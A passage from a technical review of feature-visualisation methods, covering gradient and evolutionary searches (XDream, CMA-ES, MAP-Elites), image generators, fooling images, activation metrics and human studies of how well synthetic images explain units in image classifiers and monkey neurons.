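**Zero gradients.** If the toy search starts at (0.1, 0.1, 0.6), the sums for a and b are −0.3 and −0.4. Both neurons return zero, and a small change to any pixel leaves them at zero, so every entry in the gradient is zero and the image never changes. This is easy to spot because the activation stays at exactly the same value from the first step. Starting from a different image often helps. When the only inactive ReLU is the target's own, the researcher can instead maximise the sum that goes into it.

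Gradient ascent on a category's softmax probability, p, slows when p is close to 0 or 1, because the derivative of p with respect to the category's raw score is p(1 − p). When 1,000 categories are equally likely, p is 0.001 and the derivative is about 0.001. At p = 0.9999 the derivative is about 0.0001, so the search almost stops even though the raw score could still rise a long way. Maximising the logarithm of p changes the derivative to 1 − p, which fixes the problem at low probabilities but not at high ones. Olah and colleagues tried an equivalent of this and found it no better than maximising p itself, so small gradients at the start can't be the whole reason why probabilities give worse pictures than raw scores.

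Raw scores avoid saturation but may give a less specific image. Nguyen and colleagues point out that maximising the score for "hartebeest" is likely to also raise the score for "impala", because the two antelopes look alike. A researcher who wants to see what distinguishes one category from similar ones therefore has a reason to use probabilities, despite their weaker gradients.

Erhan and colleagues found in 2009 that runs starting from different random images often end in similar pictures. This similarity suggests that the unit responds to only one thing, which is misleading if it responds to several. For example, one GoogLeNet unit appeared to detect the tops of dogs' heads until Olah and colleagues generated several images at once and added a term to the objective that rewarded differences between them. Some of the new images had no eyes, and the unit turned out to respond mainly to fur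 texture. Generating four images takes about four times as much computation as generating one, and rewarding differences can introduce details unrelated to the unit.

Gradient ascent needs a useful derivative, which some operations lack. Rounding each pixel to one of 256 brightness levels produces a step function whose slope is zero almost everywhere. A network that returns only the name of the winning category has the same problem, because a small change to the image normally leaves the name unchanged. Text is difficult for a similar reason, because a word cannot be changed by a small numerical amount.

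Sometimes the researcher can move an operation that has no useful derivative out of the gradient's path, for example by rounding the pixels only after the search has finished. A regulariser doesn't need a derivative if the program applies it directly to the image between steps, as Nguyen and colleagues describe. But if the operation is part of the target, backpropagation gives no useful gradient for any layer before it, even if the researcher has all the network's weights.

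## Running a population-based search

A population-based search uses only the scores, so it can run despite a rounding step or a missing derivative. According to Xiao and Kreiman's notes on the XDream code, a researcher applying the software to a new target mainly has to rewrite the function that collects the scores. The algorithms below differ in how they use one set of scores to produce the next set of images.

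### XDream's genetic algorithm

XDream starts with 20 random codes and gets a score y for the image that each one produces. As Xiao and Kreiman describe it, the algorithm then gives each code a weight

w = exp((y − y_min) / k), with k = (standard deviation of the scores) / s

where y_min is the lowest score in the generation and s is a setting called selectivity. A code's weight divided by the sum of all the weights is its probability of becoming a parent each time the algorithm draws one.

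Suppose four codes score 1, 2, 3 and 4, and s is 2. The standard deviation is 1.118, so k is 0.559. The weights are 1, 5.98, 35.8 and 214.1, which give probabilities of 0.39%, 2.33%, 13.93% and 83.35%. Scores of 10, 20, 30 and 40 would give the same probabilities, because k grows with the spread of the scores. The same selectivity therefore works for units with very different ranges of activation. With 20 codes, the probability is less concentrated on the best code, which gets roughly 45% if the scores follow a bell curve.

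To make a new code, the algorithm draws two parents and copies a random half of the 4,096 numbers from one and the rest from the other. It then adds small random amounts, drawn from a Gaussian distribution centred on zero, to a random half of the new code's numbers. It makes 20 new codes this way, and they replace the old ones. Both draws can pick the same parent, and the new code is then just a mutated copy. In the four-code example, the best code would be both parents about 69% of the time.

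Under this rule no code survives unchanged, so the search can lose its best image. The monkey experiments used a version that kept the ten best codes from each generation and added 30 new ones. Showing those ten images again took a quarter of the evaluations, but it rescored them, which matters when a neuron's response to the same image varies.

### Estimating a gradient from scores

Xiao and Kreiman also tested two algorithms that keep one central code, c, instead of a set of parents. In each round, both draw n random changes and, for each change δ, score the codes c + δ and c − δ. Such pairs are called *antithetic* because the two codes lie at equal distances on opposite sides of c.

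The *finite-difference* version moves the centre by

c ← c + η Σ (y₊ − y₋) δ / ‖δ‖²

where y₊ and y₋ are the two scores in a pair, η is the step size, and ‖δ‖ is the sum of the absolute values in δ. Take a code of only two numbers, with a score of 2 at the centre and a gradient of (3, 1). The change (0.1, −0.1) gives scores of 2.2 and 1.8, and adds 0.4 × (0.1, −0.1) / 0.04 = (1, −1) to the sum. The change (0.1, 0.1) gives scores of 2.4 and 1.6 and adds (2, 2). The total is (3, 1), the true gradient, after four evaluations.

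The estimate is exact here because the score is linear and two directions at right angles cover the whole of a two-number code. In a space of 4,096 dimensions, ten random directions capture on average only about 0.24% of the gradient's squared length. But a small enough step still raises a noise-free score, since each pair moves the centre towards its better side. The ten pairs take 20 evaluations, far fewer than changing the numbers one at a time. Subtracting one score in a pair from the other also removes whatever they share, including the score at the centre and any curvature that affects both sides equally.

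*Natural evolution strategies* tries to raise the average score of a whole cloud of codes, which it draws from a Gaussian distribution of width σ around the centre. Its update is

c ← c + η · (1 / nσ²) Σ (y₊ − y₋) δ

This rule divides every change by the same constant, whereas the finite-difference rule divides each change by its own squared length. Nearly all random changes to 4,096 numbers have about the same length, so the two rules would move the centre in almost the same direction given the same scores.

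The main difference is that natural evolution strategies also adjusts σ. σ grows when codes further out than expected score better, and shrinks when closer ones do. Xiao and Kreiman use a single σ for the whole code. They tried a separate σ for each number in the code and got much worse results, presumably because the scores contain too little information to set thousands of values.

### CMA-ES

CMA-ES also samples around a centre, the mean m, but it can stretch the cloud of samples in some directions and squeeze it in others. It draws each candidate as

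z = m + σAu

where u is a list of independent random numbers, σ is the overall step size and A is a table that shapes the cloud. The covariance matrix C, which equals A multiplied by its own transpose, records how much each number in the code varies and which numbers vary together. At the start C is the identity matrix, so the cloud is a sphere.

After scoring the candidates, CMA-ES ranks them and moves the mean to a weighted average of the best,

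m ← Σ wᵢzᵢ

with larger weights for higher ranks. Because only the order matters, one freakishly high response from a neuron has no more influence than any other first place. In XDream's genetic algorithm, the same response could give its code almost every parent slot.

The step size σ depends on the path the mean has taken over the last few generations. If recent moves point the same way, the path is longer than expected by chance and σ grows. If they cancel each other out, σ shrinks.

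The covariance update is

C ← (1 − c₁ − c_μ)C + c₁ppᵀ + c_μ Σ wᵢvᵢvᵢᵀ

where p is the recent path of the mean, vᵢ is the move from the old mean to a successful candidate (divided by σ), and c₁ and c_μ are small learning rates. The term vvᵀ is a table of every entry in v multiplied by every other. For v = (2, 1), its entries are 4, 2, 2 and 1. The positive 2 makes later candidates more likely to change both numbers in the same direction.

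Drawing new candidates requires A, and the original algorithm gets A by decomposing C, which takes on the order of 4,096³, or 69 billion, operations. CholeskyCMA stores A and its inverse and updates them directly, so the work grows with the square of the code's length instead of the cube. DiagonalCMA, which keeps only the diagonal of C, needs just the square roots of those entries, but it can't record that two numbers should change together. Wang and Ponce measured these times for 3,000 evaluations of units in AlexNet, an image classifier, with images in batches of 40:

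| Optimiser | What it stores about the shape of the cloud | Average time per run |
|---|---|---|
| CMA-ES | Full 4,096 × 4,096 covariance | 97.0 s |
| CholeskyCMA | A factor of the covariance, and its inverse | 42.4 s |
| Genetic algorithm | Nothing | 16.6 s |
| DiagonalCMA | 4,096 variances | 6.6 s |

The genetic algorithm took longer than DiagonalCMA even though it has no covariance to update, so the times also reflect how efficiently each program was written.

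Most of the covariance computation had almost no effect. The default learning rates are proportional to 1/n², where n is the length of the code, so they are tiny when n is 4,096. Wang and Ponce compared the cloud's variance in its widest and narrowest directions at the end of a run. The ratio, which would be 1 for a perfect sphere, was 1.0027 for full CMA-ES and 1.0002 for CholeskyCMA. It was only about 1.12 for DiagonalCMA, which learns faster.

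The search still narrowed, mainly because the mean code grew longer. The average angle between two codes in a generation fell from 90 to about 29 degrees, although the spread of the codes fell only from 3.0 to 2.31. The angle matters because, in this generator, a code's direction determines what the picture shows, while its length mostly sets the contrast.

Wang and Ponce used this to design SphereCMA, which drops the covariance, keeps every code at a fixed length of 300 and reduces the angle on a preset schedule. They advise against fixing the length for other generators, such as BigGAN and StyleGAN, where a longer code also changes the image's content.

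### One forward pass, a thousand scores

A photograph classifier returns a score for all 1,000 of its categories each time it runs. An archive search uses all of these scores, whereas the searches above use only one. *Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites* (Mouret and Clune, 2015) describes the best-known version, MAP-Elites, which keeps a grid of cells that each hold at most one solution. The algorithm first places random solutions in the grid. It then repeatedly picks an occupied cell at random, makes a changed copy of the solution in it and scores the copy. The copy goes into the cell that matches its features if that cell is empty or the copy scores higher than the solution already there.

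Nguyen and colleagues adapted this to a classifier in their 2014 work on fooling images. Each category has a cell that holds its champion, the image that has scored highest for that category so far. A new image can replace the champion of every category where it scores higher, so the same image may occupy several cells.

Running a separate search of 10,000 evaluations for each of 1,000 categories would take 10 million forward passes, and each category would have only its own 10,000 images to choose from. In an archive, every image is a candidate for all 1,000 categories without extra forward passes. This also works for hidden units, since the same forward pass computes their activations.

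Gradient ascent can't share computation between categories in this way. The direction that raises the "goldfish" score differs from the one that raises the "ostrich" score, so each category needs its own objective, its own backward pass and, after the first step, its own image. At 1,000 steps per category, 1,000 categories take a million gradient steps, which is equivalent to two to three million forward passes. An archive search uses less computation only if it finds good images for all the categories before reaching that total. For the photograph classifier, Nguyen and colleagues averaged each image's confidence over ten crops, so each evaluation took ten forward passes, and the same amount of computation would be enough to evaluate only 200,000 to 300,000 images.

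An image scored for every category may still help with only one. According to Chatzilygeroudis, Cully and colleagues (2020) in *Quality-Diversity Optimization*, the central hypothesis of archive search is that solving many related problems together is faster than solving them one by one. Good solutions to similar problems are likely to resemble each other, and a candidate that fails at one problem may be a useful starting point for another. They also describe a drawback of choosing parents at random. In an archive of 1,000 champions, even the most promising has only a 1 in 1,000 chance of being the next parent.

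Researchers measure this exchange by counting *goal switches*, in which the new champion of one category descends from the champion of another. According to a University of Oslo page about evolving sounds, goal switches made up 63.2% of new champions in the sound experiments, compared with 17.9% in earlier experiments with images.

The minority of offspring that move to a different cell from their parents may still matter. *Many-objective Optimization via Voting for Elites* (2023) tested an archive of only 50 images on a problem with 14 objectives. The archive beat a simple single-objective search, and its performance depended on these offspring. Mouret and Clune cite a later image experiment in which the archive found better solutions for each cell than separate searches did. In 2014, however, Nguyen and colleagues reported, without showing the data, that separate searches gave the same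 results, and they chose the archive because it took less computation. It is therefore easier to defend the claim that an archive saves computation than the claim that it improves quality.

Shared ancestry also makes the pictures harder to interpret. In one run the champions for three kinds of lizard looked alike, and in another run they shared a different pattern. A resemblance between two units' images may come from a common ancestor as well as from what the units respond to.

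### Choosing the settings

The number of evaluations is the population size multiplied by the number of generations. XDream's standard run is 500 generations of 20 images, while Wang and Ponce used 75 generations of 40. For a fixed number of evaluations, a larger population gives the algorithm more candidates to compare in each generation, but fewer generations in which to use the results.

Xiao and Kreiman arrived at these defaults for the genetic algorithm:

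- **Population size:** 20 codes
- **Mutation rate:** 0.5, the share of a code's numbers that may change
- **Mutation size:** 0.5, the scale of the Gaussian changes
- **Selectivity:** 2
- **Heritability:** 0.5, the share of numbers that come from one of the two parents

They found these values by changing one setting at a time on 12 output units, then varied each setting around its default on 40 other units, from layers whose activity resembles that of a high-level visual area in the monkey brain. The final activation changed little across a wide range of values. They were surprised that extremely high selectivity did only mild harm. Changing heritability made so little difference that they concluded recombination isn't essential.

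The search failed only when its parameters were set to extreme values. With a population of 1 or a selectivity of 0, the scores don't affect which codes become parents, so the search moves at random. With a mutation rate or size of 0, the search can only reshuffle numbers from the first generation.

This study is good evidence that a researcher can start from the defaults, but it varied one setting at a time, so it couldn't detect combinations that work badly together. In 2019 the authors also expected noisy targets to need quite different values. Their 2020 paper tuned the settings separately for noisy and noise-free targets, and reports no significant advantage from tuning them to a particular problem.

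The starting codes matter little too. Xiao and Kreiman repeated the search for each unit from ten random sets of codes, and the final activation typically varied by less than 10%. They also tried starting from the 20 photographs, out of more than 1.4 million, that the unit responded to most. This helped somewhat in the deeper layers and made no significant difference in an early one, but an experimenter recording from a neuron won't have such photographs.

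If the target's responses are noisy, the researcher must also decide how many times to show each image. Xiao and Kreiman simulated a neuron that fires about 20 spikes in response to a good image, with Poisson noise, which gives a standard deviation of about 4.5 spikes, or 22%. Averaging three presentations reduces this to 13%, but a search limited to 10,000 presentations can then test only 3,333 different images. In their 2019 tests, repetition helped only the finite-difference search, which depends on small differences between scores. The other two algorithms did better when every presentation showed a new image.

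### How a failing search looks

In a successful run, the scores rise quickly and then level off. In Xiao and Kreiman's example, a "goldfish" output, they levelled off at about generation 300 of 500. A search that gets stuck produces a curve of the same shape at lower scores, so the curve alone can't show whether a run succeeded. A better test is to run the search again from different starting codes. If the new run reaches a much higher score, the first one got stuck.

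Mutations that are too small can cause an early plateau. When Nguyen and colleagues evolved colour images pixel by pixel, each of the 196,608 values initially had a 10% chance of mutating, and this rate halved every 1,000 generations. Unless the schedule had a lower limit, a new image after 15,000 generations differed from its parent in less than one value on average. This schedule may partly explain why the median confidence was only 21.59% after 20,000 generations.

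Another cause is loss of variety. If one code supplies most of the parents for several generations, the population soon consists of its close relatives, and recombining them produces almost nothing new. The average distance between codes falls while the score is still low. A CMA-ES run also narrows as it succeeds, so a fall in variety is a problem only if it comes before the score has risen. Mouret and Clune list common remedies, such as raising the mutation rate when progress stalls or selecting parents that differ from each other. They add that searches still tend to settle early on one or a few good solutions.

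If a unit returns zero for every image, the search cannot rank them. The standard deviation in XDream's formula is then zero and the weights are undefined, so the program has to handle this case separately. A varied first generation makes an all-zero result less likely, because a single image that activates the unit is enough to start the search.

When the scores are mostly noise, the search drifts. XDream scales its weights to the spread of the scores, so it picks parents just as decisively from random scores as from meaningful ones. In CMA-ES, the mean takes a random walk. The pictures keep changing, and with this generator they can also gain contrast as the code moves away from its starting point, so drift is easy to mistake for progress. Wang and Ponce found that the path of the mean is also unreliable evidence of progress, because when plotted along its main directions it formed smooth,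 wave-like curves both in real runs and in control runs driven only by noise.

They therefore compared the neuron's responses in the first two generations with those in the last two. In two of their 14 monkey experiments, neither optimiser they tested produced a significant rise. The highest single score is a poor measure of improvement. If 40 images would each produce 20 spikes on average, the highest of the 40 recorded responses will typically be about 30. An experimenter who wants to report the activation of the final image should show that image again several times after the search ends.

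## Choosing the space of images to search

Every search needs an *encoding*, a rule that turns the values the search changes into an image. Those values may be pixels, the numbers in an image code or the words of a text prompt. A population-based search for a large colour image becomes computationally practical mainly when it has fewer numbers to set or each number changes the image in a more useful way.

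Suppose a unit responds to the average brightness of a patch of 100 pixels. If a mutation changes each pixel independently by about 0.1, most of the changes cancel out and the average moves by only about 0.01. If one number in the encoding sets the brightness of the whole patch, changing it by 0.1 moves the average by 0.1. But the search can then no longer find an image in which those 100 pixels differ.

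### Pixels against patterns

In their 2014 work on fooling images, Nguyen and colleagues ran the same archive search with two encodings. The first stored each pixel separately, as one number for digits and three for colour images. The second used a *compositional pattern-producing network* (CPPN), a small network that takes a pixel's position and returns its brightness or colour. The CPPN runs once per pixel to draw the whole image.

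Each node in a CPPN applies a simple function, such as a sine or a Gaussian. A Gaussian of the horizontal position makes the left and right halves mirror each other, and a sine of the vertical position repeats a pattern down the image. Evolution starts with no hidden nodes, then adds them and changes the connections and weights. A single mutation can therefore alter the whole image and still leave it regular.

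The targets were LeNet, a digit classifier with an error rate of 0.94%, and a version of AlexNet trained on ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs in 1,000 categories.

| Classifier | Encoding | Generations | Median confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet | Pixels | 200 | 99.99% |
| LeNet | CPPN | 200 | 99.99% |
| AlexNet | Pixels | 20,000 | 21.59% |
| AlexNet | CPPN | 5,000 | 88.11% |

The pixel encoding did as well as the CPPN when it had only 784 pixels to set. On AlexNet, the CPPN reached about four times the median confidence of the pixel search in a quarter of the generations. The shrinking mutation rate in the pixel search may explain part of this gap. The pixel search still reached at least 99% confidence in 45 of the 1,000 categories.

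### What the high confidences showed

AlexNet's median confidence in the CPPN images, 88.11%, was similar to its confidence on real photographs, but people who didn't know the category couldn't name what most of the images showed. Some made more sense once people knew the category. The "starfish" image had the orange of a starfish and the blue of water, and the "baseball" image had red stitching on white. Many images repeated one element, and removing some of the copies often lowered AlexNet's confidence slightly.

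The CPPN's limits can't fully explain this result, because the encoding can produce recognisable objects. On PicBreeder, a website where people choose which pictures become parents, users had already evolved CPPN images that both people and an ImageNet classifier could recognise. The search guided by the classifier's score didn't find such images.

Nguyen and colleagues suggest that this happens because a classifier only has to separate its categories from each other. It divides the space of all possible images into regions, and the region for "starfish" may be far larger than the part that photographs of starfish occupy. An image deep inside the region can therefore get very high confidence even if it is far from any photograph. The classifier computes p(y|X), the probability of category y given image X, but not p(X), the probability of image X occurring at all.

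High confidence is good evidence that the search succeeded and that the image contains features sufficient for the network to assign the category, but poor evidence that the image looks like a typical member. Low confidence is also ambiguous. The CPPN search did worst on cats and dogs, possibly because an image had to score high for one breed and low for many similar ones.

Testing the images on a second network helps show whether their features are specific to the first. When the two ImageNet networks differed only in their random starting weights, they assigned the same category to 64.4% of the images on average, but both were more than 99% confident for only 6.1%. Between AlexNet and GoogLeNet, which have different designs, agreement was 20.7% in one direction and 17.3% in the other. These rates are far above chance, so the searches found some features that different networks share, along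 with many that they don't.

### Comparing image generators

A generator is trained on photographs before the search begins, whereas a CPPN has no information about them until evolution shapes it. The generator with 4,096-number codes belongs to the DeePSiM family. Alexey Dosovitskiy and Thomas Brox trained each generator in this family to reconstruct photographs from the activity in one layer of CaffeNet, in this case fc6, which is near the end of the network.

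Xiao and Kreiman ran XDream with eight of these generators and with raw pixels, using 10,000 images per search. The target units came from an early layer (conv2), a late layer (fc6) and the output layer (fc8) of CaffeNet, and from the output layer of Inception-ResNet-v2. For most targets, pixels did poorly, while the generators built on conv4 and later layers mostly did similarly well. The conv3 and fc8 generators did worse than those built on neighbouring layers. They suspect that the activity in fc8 is too specialised for classification to describe images in general.

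Searching pixels directly worked as well as using the generators when the target unit was in conv2. Xiao and Kreiman conclude that it is relatively easy to uncover what these units respond to. It probably also helps that each unit receives input from only a small part of the image. In CaffeNet, this is a patch of 51 × 51 pixels (7,803 colour values), about 5% of the image. Someone who wants to visualise an early layer without gradients may therefore not need a generator.

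The comparison suggests that the generator needn't match the target layer, since generators built on several different layers worked for the same units, and the same generators worked for two different networks. It doesn't isolate what makes a generator good, because generators built on later layers also have more parameters.

Xiao and Kreiman (2020) also compared two versions of the fc6 generator, one trained on ImageNet, which mostly shows objects, and one trained on Places365, which shows scenes. They tested each version on CaffeNet and on PlacesCNN, a network with the same design trained to classify scenes. The scene generator did about as well as the object generator on both networks.

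This is good evidence that the generator doesn't have to learn from the same photographs as the target. However, both generators learned from photographs and reconstruct images from the activity of a convolutional network. Xiao and Kreiman suggest that DeePSiM generators may be unusually well suited to this task because their codes represent images in much the same way as the networks they were tested on.

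### Some directions matter far more than others

A code of 4,096 numbers is still long for a search limited to a few thousand evaluations. Wang and Ponce (2021), in *The Geometry of Deep Generative Image Models and its Applications*, measured how much of that length matters. They used a distance between images, d, that compares the activity two images produce in a trained network and roughly matches human judgements of similarity. For a small change δ to a code h,

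d²(h, h + δ) ≈ δᵀHδ

where H is a table with 4,096 rows and columns. H has a set of special directions at right angles to each other, called eigenvectors, each with an eigenvalue that shows how fast the image changes along it. If two directions have eigenvalues of 100 and 0.01, a step of length 0.1 changes the image by a distance of 1 along the first and only 0.01 along the second.

In all seven generators they analysed, the eigenvalues covered five to ten orders of magnitude, and a few directions accounted for most of the change in the image. These directions were also similar in different parts of the code space, most consistently in DeePSiM and generators of similar design. More than half of the people in a viewing test saw no change in the image along the least important directions.

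Random mutations hide these differences. A random direction combines all the eigenvectors, so the rate at which it changes the image is a weighted average of the eigenvalues. In 4,096 dimensions, the variance of this rate between random directions is about 1/2,000 of the variance of the eigenvalues. Mutations therefore all seem about equally effective, although on average about 80% of a mutation's squared length lies outside the 800 most important directions.

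Wang and Ponce (2022) compared these directions with the paths of 1,050 searches on network units. The searches travelled furthest along the top 800 or so directions, and among these the average distance rose with the logarithm of the eigenvalue (a correlation of 0.74). The image hardly changes along the other directions, so the search drifts at random there, without guidance from the scores.

The evidence from real neurons is weaker. In 264 monkey experiments the correlation was 0.32, compared with about 0.2 in control searches driven only by noise. The cut-off of 800 is approximate, since values from 600 to 1,000 gave similar results.

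SphereCMA uses this geometry by controlling the angle between codes. Another use is to leave out the directions that hardly matter, which Wang and Ponce report can reduce the search to about 500 numbers. A finite-difference gradient would then take 501 evaluations, so a budget of 3,000 would cover five.

Calculating H requires derivatives of the generator and the image distance but not of the target, which can remain a black box. A researcher can therefore calculate H once and reuse it for every target. However, a unit may respond to a fine detail that has little effect on the distance measure, and the shortened code may no longer be able to produce that detail.

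The number of directions that affect a unit's response also depends on the unit. Wang and Ponce examined five units in each of AlexNet's eight layers and found that early units responded to changes in few directions, while units in the last three layers responded to many more. This fits XDream's finding that conv2 units are easy to optimise for.

### Does the picture show the unit or the generator?

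A generator search can only find images that the generator can make, so the generator may be responsible for how the result looks. Encodings can leave a recognisable style. Nguyen and colleagues retrained AlexNet with an extra category containing 9,000 of their CPPN fooling images. The retrained network put 45 of 70 PicBreeder images into this category, although those images showed recognisable objects and there were none like them among its training images.

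Rose, Johnson and colleagues (2021) offer a partial defence of DeePSiM in *Visual prototypes in the ventral stream are attuned to complexity*. They argue that its training lets it make a wider range of images than most generators of its type, including patterns that don't resemble any object.

Xiao and Kreiman examined the range of images directly by testing whether XDream could recover a picture chosen in advance. They used seven targets, including computer-rendered images, a synthetic texture, a photograph from ImageNet and public-domain pictures from NASA and the Metropolitan Museum of Art. They first searched for codes that reproduced each target, using methods with full access to the target image. The generator could make at least an approximate version of all seven.

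The genetic algorithm then received only one number per image, the distance between the candidate and the target, measured either between pixels or between activities in a layer of CaffeNet. In both cases, the search found pictures that resembled the targets within 10,000 images. Some of the remaining differences probably came from the distance measures, since pixel distance favours blurred images and the CaffeNet layer discards some information about position.

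In the 2020 paper, Xiao and Kreiman also tested XDream on artificial units with known preferences, which they built from first-layer features of AlexNet. A pattern raised a unit's activation if it appeared in a central circle and lowered it if it appeared in the surrounding ring. XDream produced patterns confined to the centre and the same size as the circle. Another unit preferred horizontal patterns in the centre and vertical ones around it, and XDream recovered that arrangement too.

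These tests make it unlikely that the generator can produce only a narrow set of images. But Xiao and Kreiman judged the matches by eye, and the tests can't establish what fraction of all possible images the generator covers, which they say is hard to quantify. A distance score is also easier to optimise than most units' activations, because it improves with every small step towards the target, whereas a selective unit may return nearly the same low value for most images.

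The recovery tests also leave the main part of the objection unanswered. A distance score depends on the whole picture, so the generator has little freedom in what it shows. But a real unit may depend only on one curved edge, in which case the generator can fill the rest of the image in its usual way without lowering the score.

In 2026, Wang and Ponce showed how much the choice of generator can matter by using the responses of the same monkey neurons to guide searches in two generators at once. They used DeePSiM, which tends to make textures, and BigGAN, which makes realistic pictures of single objects. At one recording site in a higher visual area, the DeePSiM search ended with a brown curved surface and the BigGAN search with a bird-like creature on grass. The two images produced similar firing rates, and the bird's neck had the same kind of curve as the brown surface. With only BigGAN,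 an experimenter could easily have concluded that the site preferred birds.

Across 154 pairs of searches, images from the same site were only slightly more alike than images from different sites (0.414 against 0.397 on a similarity measure based on another network). Images from the same site resembled each other mostly in small areas of the picture.

The choice of generator can also determine whether a search succeeds. In the primary visual cortex, the first cortical area to process images, all ten DeePSiM searches significantly raised the firing rate, while none of the ten BigGAN searches did. In the higher area, searches with the two generators succeeded about equally often. Units in artificial networks reached higher activations with DeePSiM than with BigGAN in every layer tested, whether the search used gradients or evolution, so using gradients doesn't remove the effect of the generator.

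Wang and Ponce acknowledge that the two generators differ in design, training and features, so their experiment can't show which difference matters. Comparing results from both generators is still a practical check, because a feature that appears with both is more likely to come from the target than one that appears with only one. However, this requires a second search, and two generators trained on similar photographs may share some biases.

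## Judging the image that comes out

A search that takes half as many evaluations saves computation only if its image is as good. Most studies judge the image by how strongly it activates the target. Raw activations aren't comparable between units, because a value of 40 may be ordinary for one unit and unattainable for another, so researchers divide the activation by a reference value.

### Relative and normalised activation

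*Relative activation* is the activation of the synthesised image divided by the highest activation in a reference set of natural images. Xiao and Kreiman used 1,431,167 ImageNet photographs as the reference set and called an image with a relative activation above 1 a *super stimulus*. For CaffeNet's "goldfish" output, the highest activation from any of these photographs was 40.55. XDream's final image, after 10,000 evaluations, gave 72.42, a relative activation of about 1.79.

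They also drew 10,000 photographs at random, to match the number of images the search had used. The best of these gave 30.67, a relative activation of 0.76. With this smaller sample as the reference set, XDream's image would have scored 2.36 instead of 1.79, so a relative activation means little without the size of the reference set. The variety of the set also matters, since for units in later layers, photographs from only ten categories gave a lower maximum than the same number from the whole collection. Bladon and Bent reported a fourfold response to a synthetic face, but they compared it with only one portrait. A large collection of faces would probably contain one that produced a stronger response than that portrait.

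The ratio also depends on the zero point of the unit's scale. Adding 20 to all of a classifier's raw scores would leave every probability unchanged but lower the goldfish ratio from 1.79 to 1.53 (92.42 / 60.55). A relative activation of 1.79 shows that the image activated the unit more than any photograph in the set did, but not that it is 79% better in any other sense.

*Normalised activation is* the activation divided by the highest value that any of the compared methods reached for that unit. It needs no photographs, which suits a benchmark of optimisers. Suppose two methods reach 72 and 90 on each of two units, so their normalised activations are 0.8 and 1 on both. If the best photograph gives 40 on the first unit and 100 on the second, the relative activations are 1.8 and 2.25 on the first but only 0.72 and 0.9 on the second. An image with a normalised activation of 1 can therefore activate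 a unit less than the best photograph does. Adding a third method that reaches 180 on both units would halve the first two methods' normalised activations without changing their images. Converting between the two scales requires the raw activations.

Two normalised activations from the same paper may have different denominators. In their first benchmark, Wang and Ponce divided by the highest activation that any of 12 optimisers reached. In the second, they divided by the highest noise-free activation across all optimisers and noise levels. In the monkey experiments, they divided by the highest average firing rate in any generation of the CholeskyCMA search, so a genetic algorithm could score above 1 there but not in the benchmarks.

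### Measuring the whole run

A plot of activation against evaluations shows how quickly a search reached its final activation, which the final value alone does not show. If one of the methods uses gradients, the horizontal axis should be in forward-pass equivalents. Some plots show the average activation of each generation, and others show the highest activation so far, which can never fall. If two curves cross, one method is better for a short run and the other for a long one.

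Another measure is the number of evaluations a search needs to reach a chosen threshold. A relative activation of 1 is a convenient threshold because it doesn't depend on which methods are being compared. Averaging only the successful runs can understate the number of evaluations needed. For example, if a method reaches the threshold after 2,000 evaluations in five of ten runs and stops without success after 10,000 in the other five, its successful runs average 2,000 evaluations, but all ten runs together take 60,000, or 12,000 per success. A method that always succeeds after 4,000 needs a third as many evaluations per success.

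Researchers measure variation between runs by repeating the search on the same unit from different starting points. The standard deviation describes how much single runs differ, whereas the standard error shrinks as the number of runs grows because it measures only the precision of the average. In Wang and Ponce's first benchmark, CMA-ES had an average normalised activation of 0.699 with a standard error of 0.004 over 1,500 runs. That corresponds to a standard deviation of about 0.15, which also includes differences between units and noise levels.

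Runs with similar activations can still produce different pictures. Xiao and Kreiman took pairs of final images for the same unit and blended their codes in steps. The blended images activated the unit more strongly than most photographs did. But in the two deepest layers they tested, the halfway image activated the unit less than either original did, so the two searches may have ended on separate peaks in activation.

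*Diversity* measures such differences, usually as the average distance between all pairs of final images. Pixel distance is a poor choice because moving a pattern of fine stripes by one pixel changes almost every value but barely changes how the image looks. A perceptual distance, based on activity in a trained network, is less sensitive to such shifts. With either distance, images of random static can appear very diverse, so diversity is useful only among images that have reached a reasonable activation.

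Perceptual distance can also show how far a set of synthetic images lies from real photographs. The *Fréchet inception distance* (FID) compares the mean and covariance of a network's activity on the two sets. A lower value means the sets are more alike. In *VITAL*, Görgün, Schiele and Fischer (2025) report values from 0.20 to more than 2,000 across classifiers and methods. For the classifier DenseNet121, the DeepInversion method had the best FID, but CLIP, a separate model that matches images with text, recognised the intended category in only 10% of DeepInversion's images.

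### What people learn from the images

A more direct test is whether the images help someone predict what the unit will do. Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) ran this test in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, using images they made with the gradient method of Olah and colleagues. Participants saw nine reference images that strongly activated a GoogLeNet channel and nine that activated it least. They then chose which of two new photographs would activate it strongly. One was among the photographs that activated the channel most and the other among those that activated it least, which made the task as easy as possible.

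The photographs were meant as a simple baseline, but people did better with them than with the synthetic images and gave their correct answers about 3.7 seconds faster. A second experiment found no significant difference between experts and lay people.

That task could favour photographs because the new images were photographs too. Borowski and colleagues reply that the purpose is to explain how units respond to natural images. This is a good answer when studying a classifier that sorts photographs, but less so when a neuroscientist wants to know whether a cell responds most strongly to something no photograph contains.

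*How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* (Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues, 2021) tested the main advantage claimed for synthetic images, that they separate what causes a unit's response from what merely occurs with it. Participants saw two copies of a photograph that strongly activated a unit, each with a 90 × 90 pixel square covered. In one copy the square was where it lowered the activation most, and in the other where it lowered it least. Participants were asked to choose the copy that activated the unit more. If a unit responds to a bird and not to the branch it sits on, someone who understands this should choose the copy with the bird uncovered.

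The table gives the share of correct answers, where guessing would give 50%.

| Test | Synthetic images | Photographs | No reference images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Borowski and colleagues, first experiment, nine strong and nine weak examples | 82% | 92% | Near 50% |
| Second experiment, nine strong and nine weak examples | 72% | 91% | – |
| Second experiment, one strong example | 64% | 73% | – |
| Zimmermann and colleagues, covered squares | 67% | 66–67% | 60% |

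In the covered-square test, synthetic images did no better than photographs, and neither helped much. Always choosing the copy with less of the main object hidden would have been right 63% of the time. The test result is good evidence against a large causal advantage for these synthetic images, but covering a square is a crude intervention and the study used only one network.

### Tests from 2025 and 2026

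Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026), in *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, found a flaw in the two-photograph test. They replaced the strongly activating reference images with photographs from the middle of each unit's ranking, which reveal very little about the unit. People were still right 60.0% of the time for ResNet-50 and 53.6% for ViT-B/32, probably because the weakly activating examples helped them rule out the wrong answer. In an earlier study, people scored 83% for ResNet-50 and 80% for ViT-B/32, but the ViT-B/32 score was further above its baseline with mid-ranking photographs.

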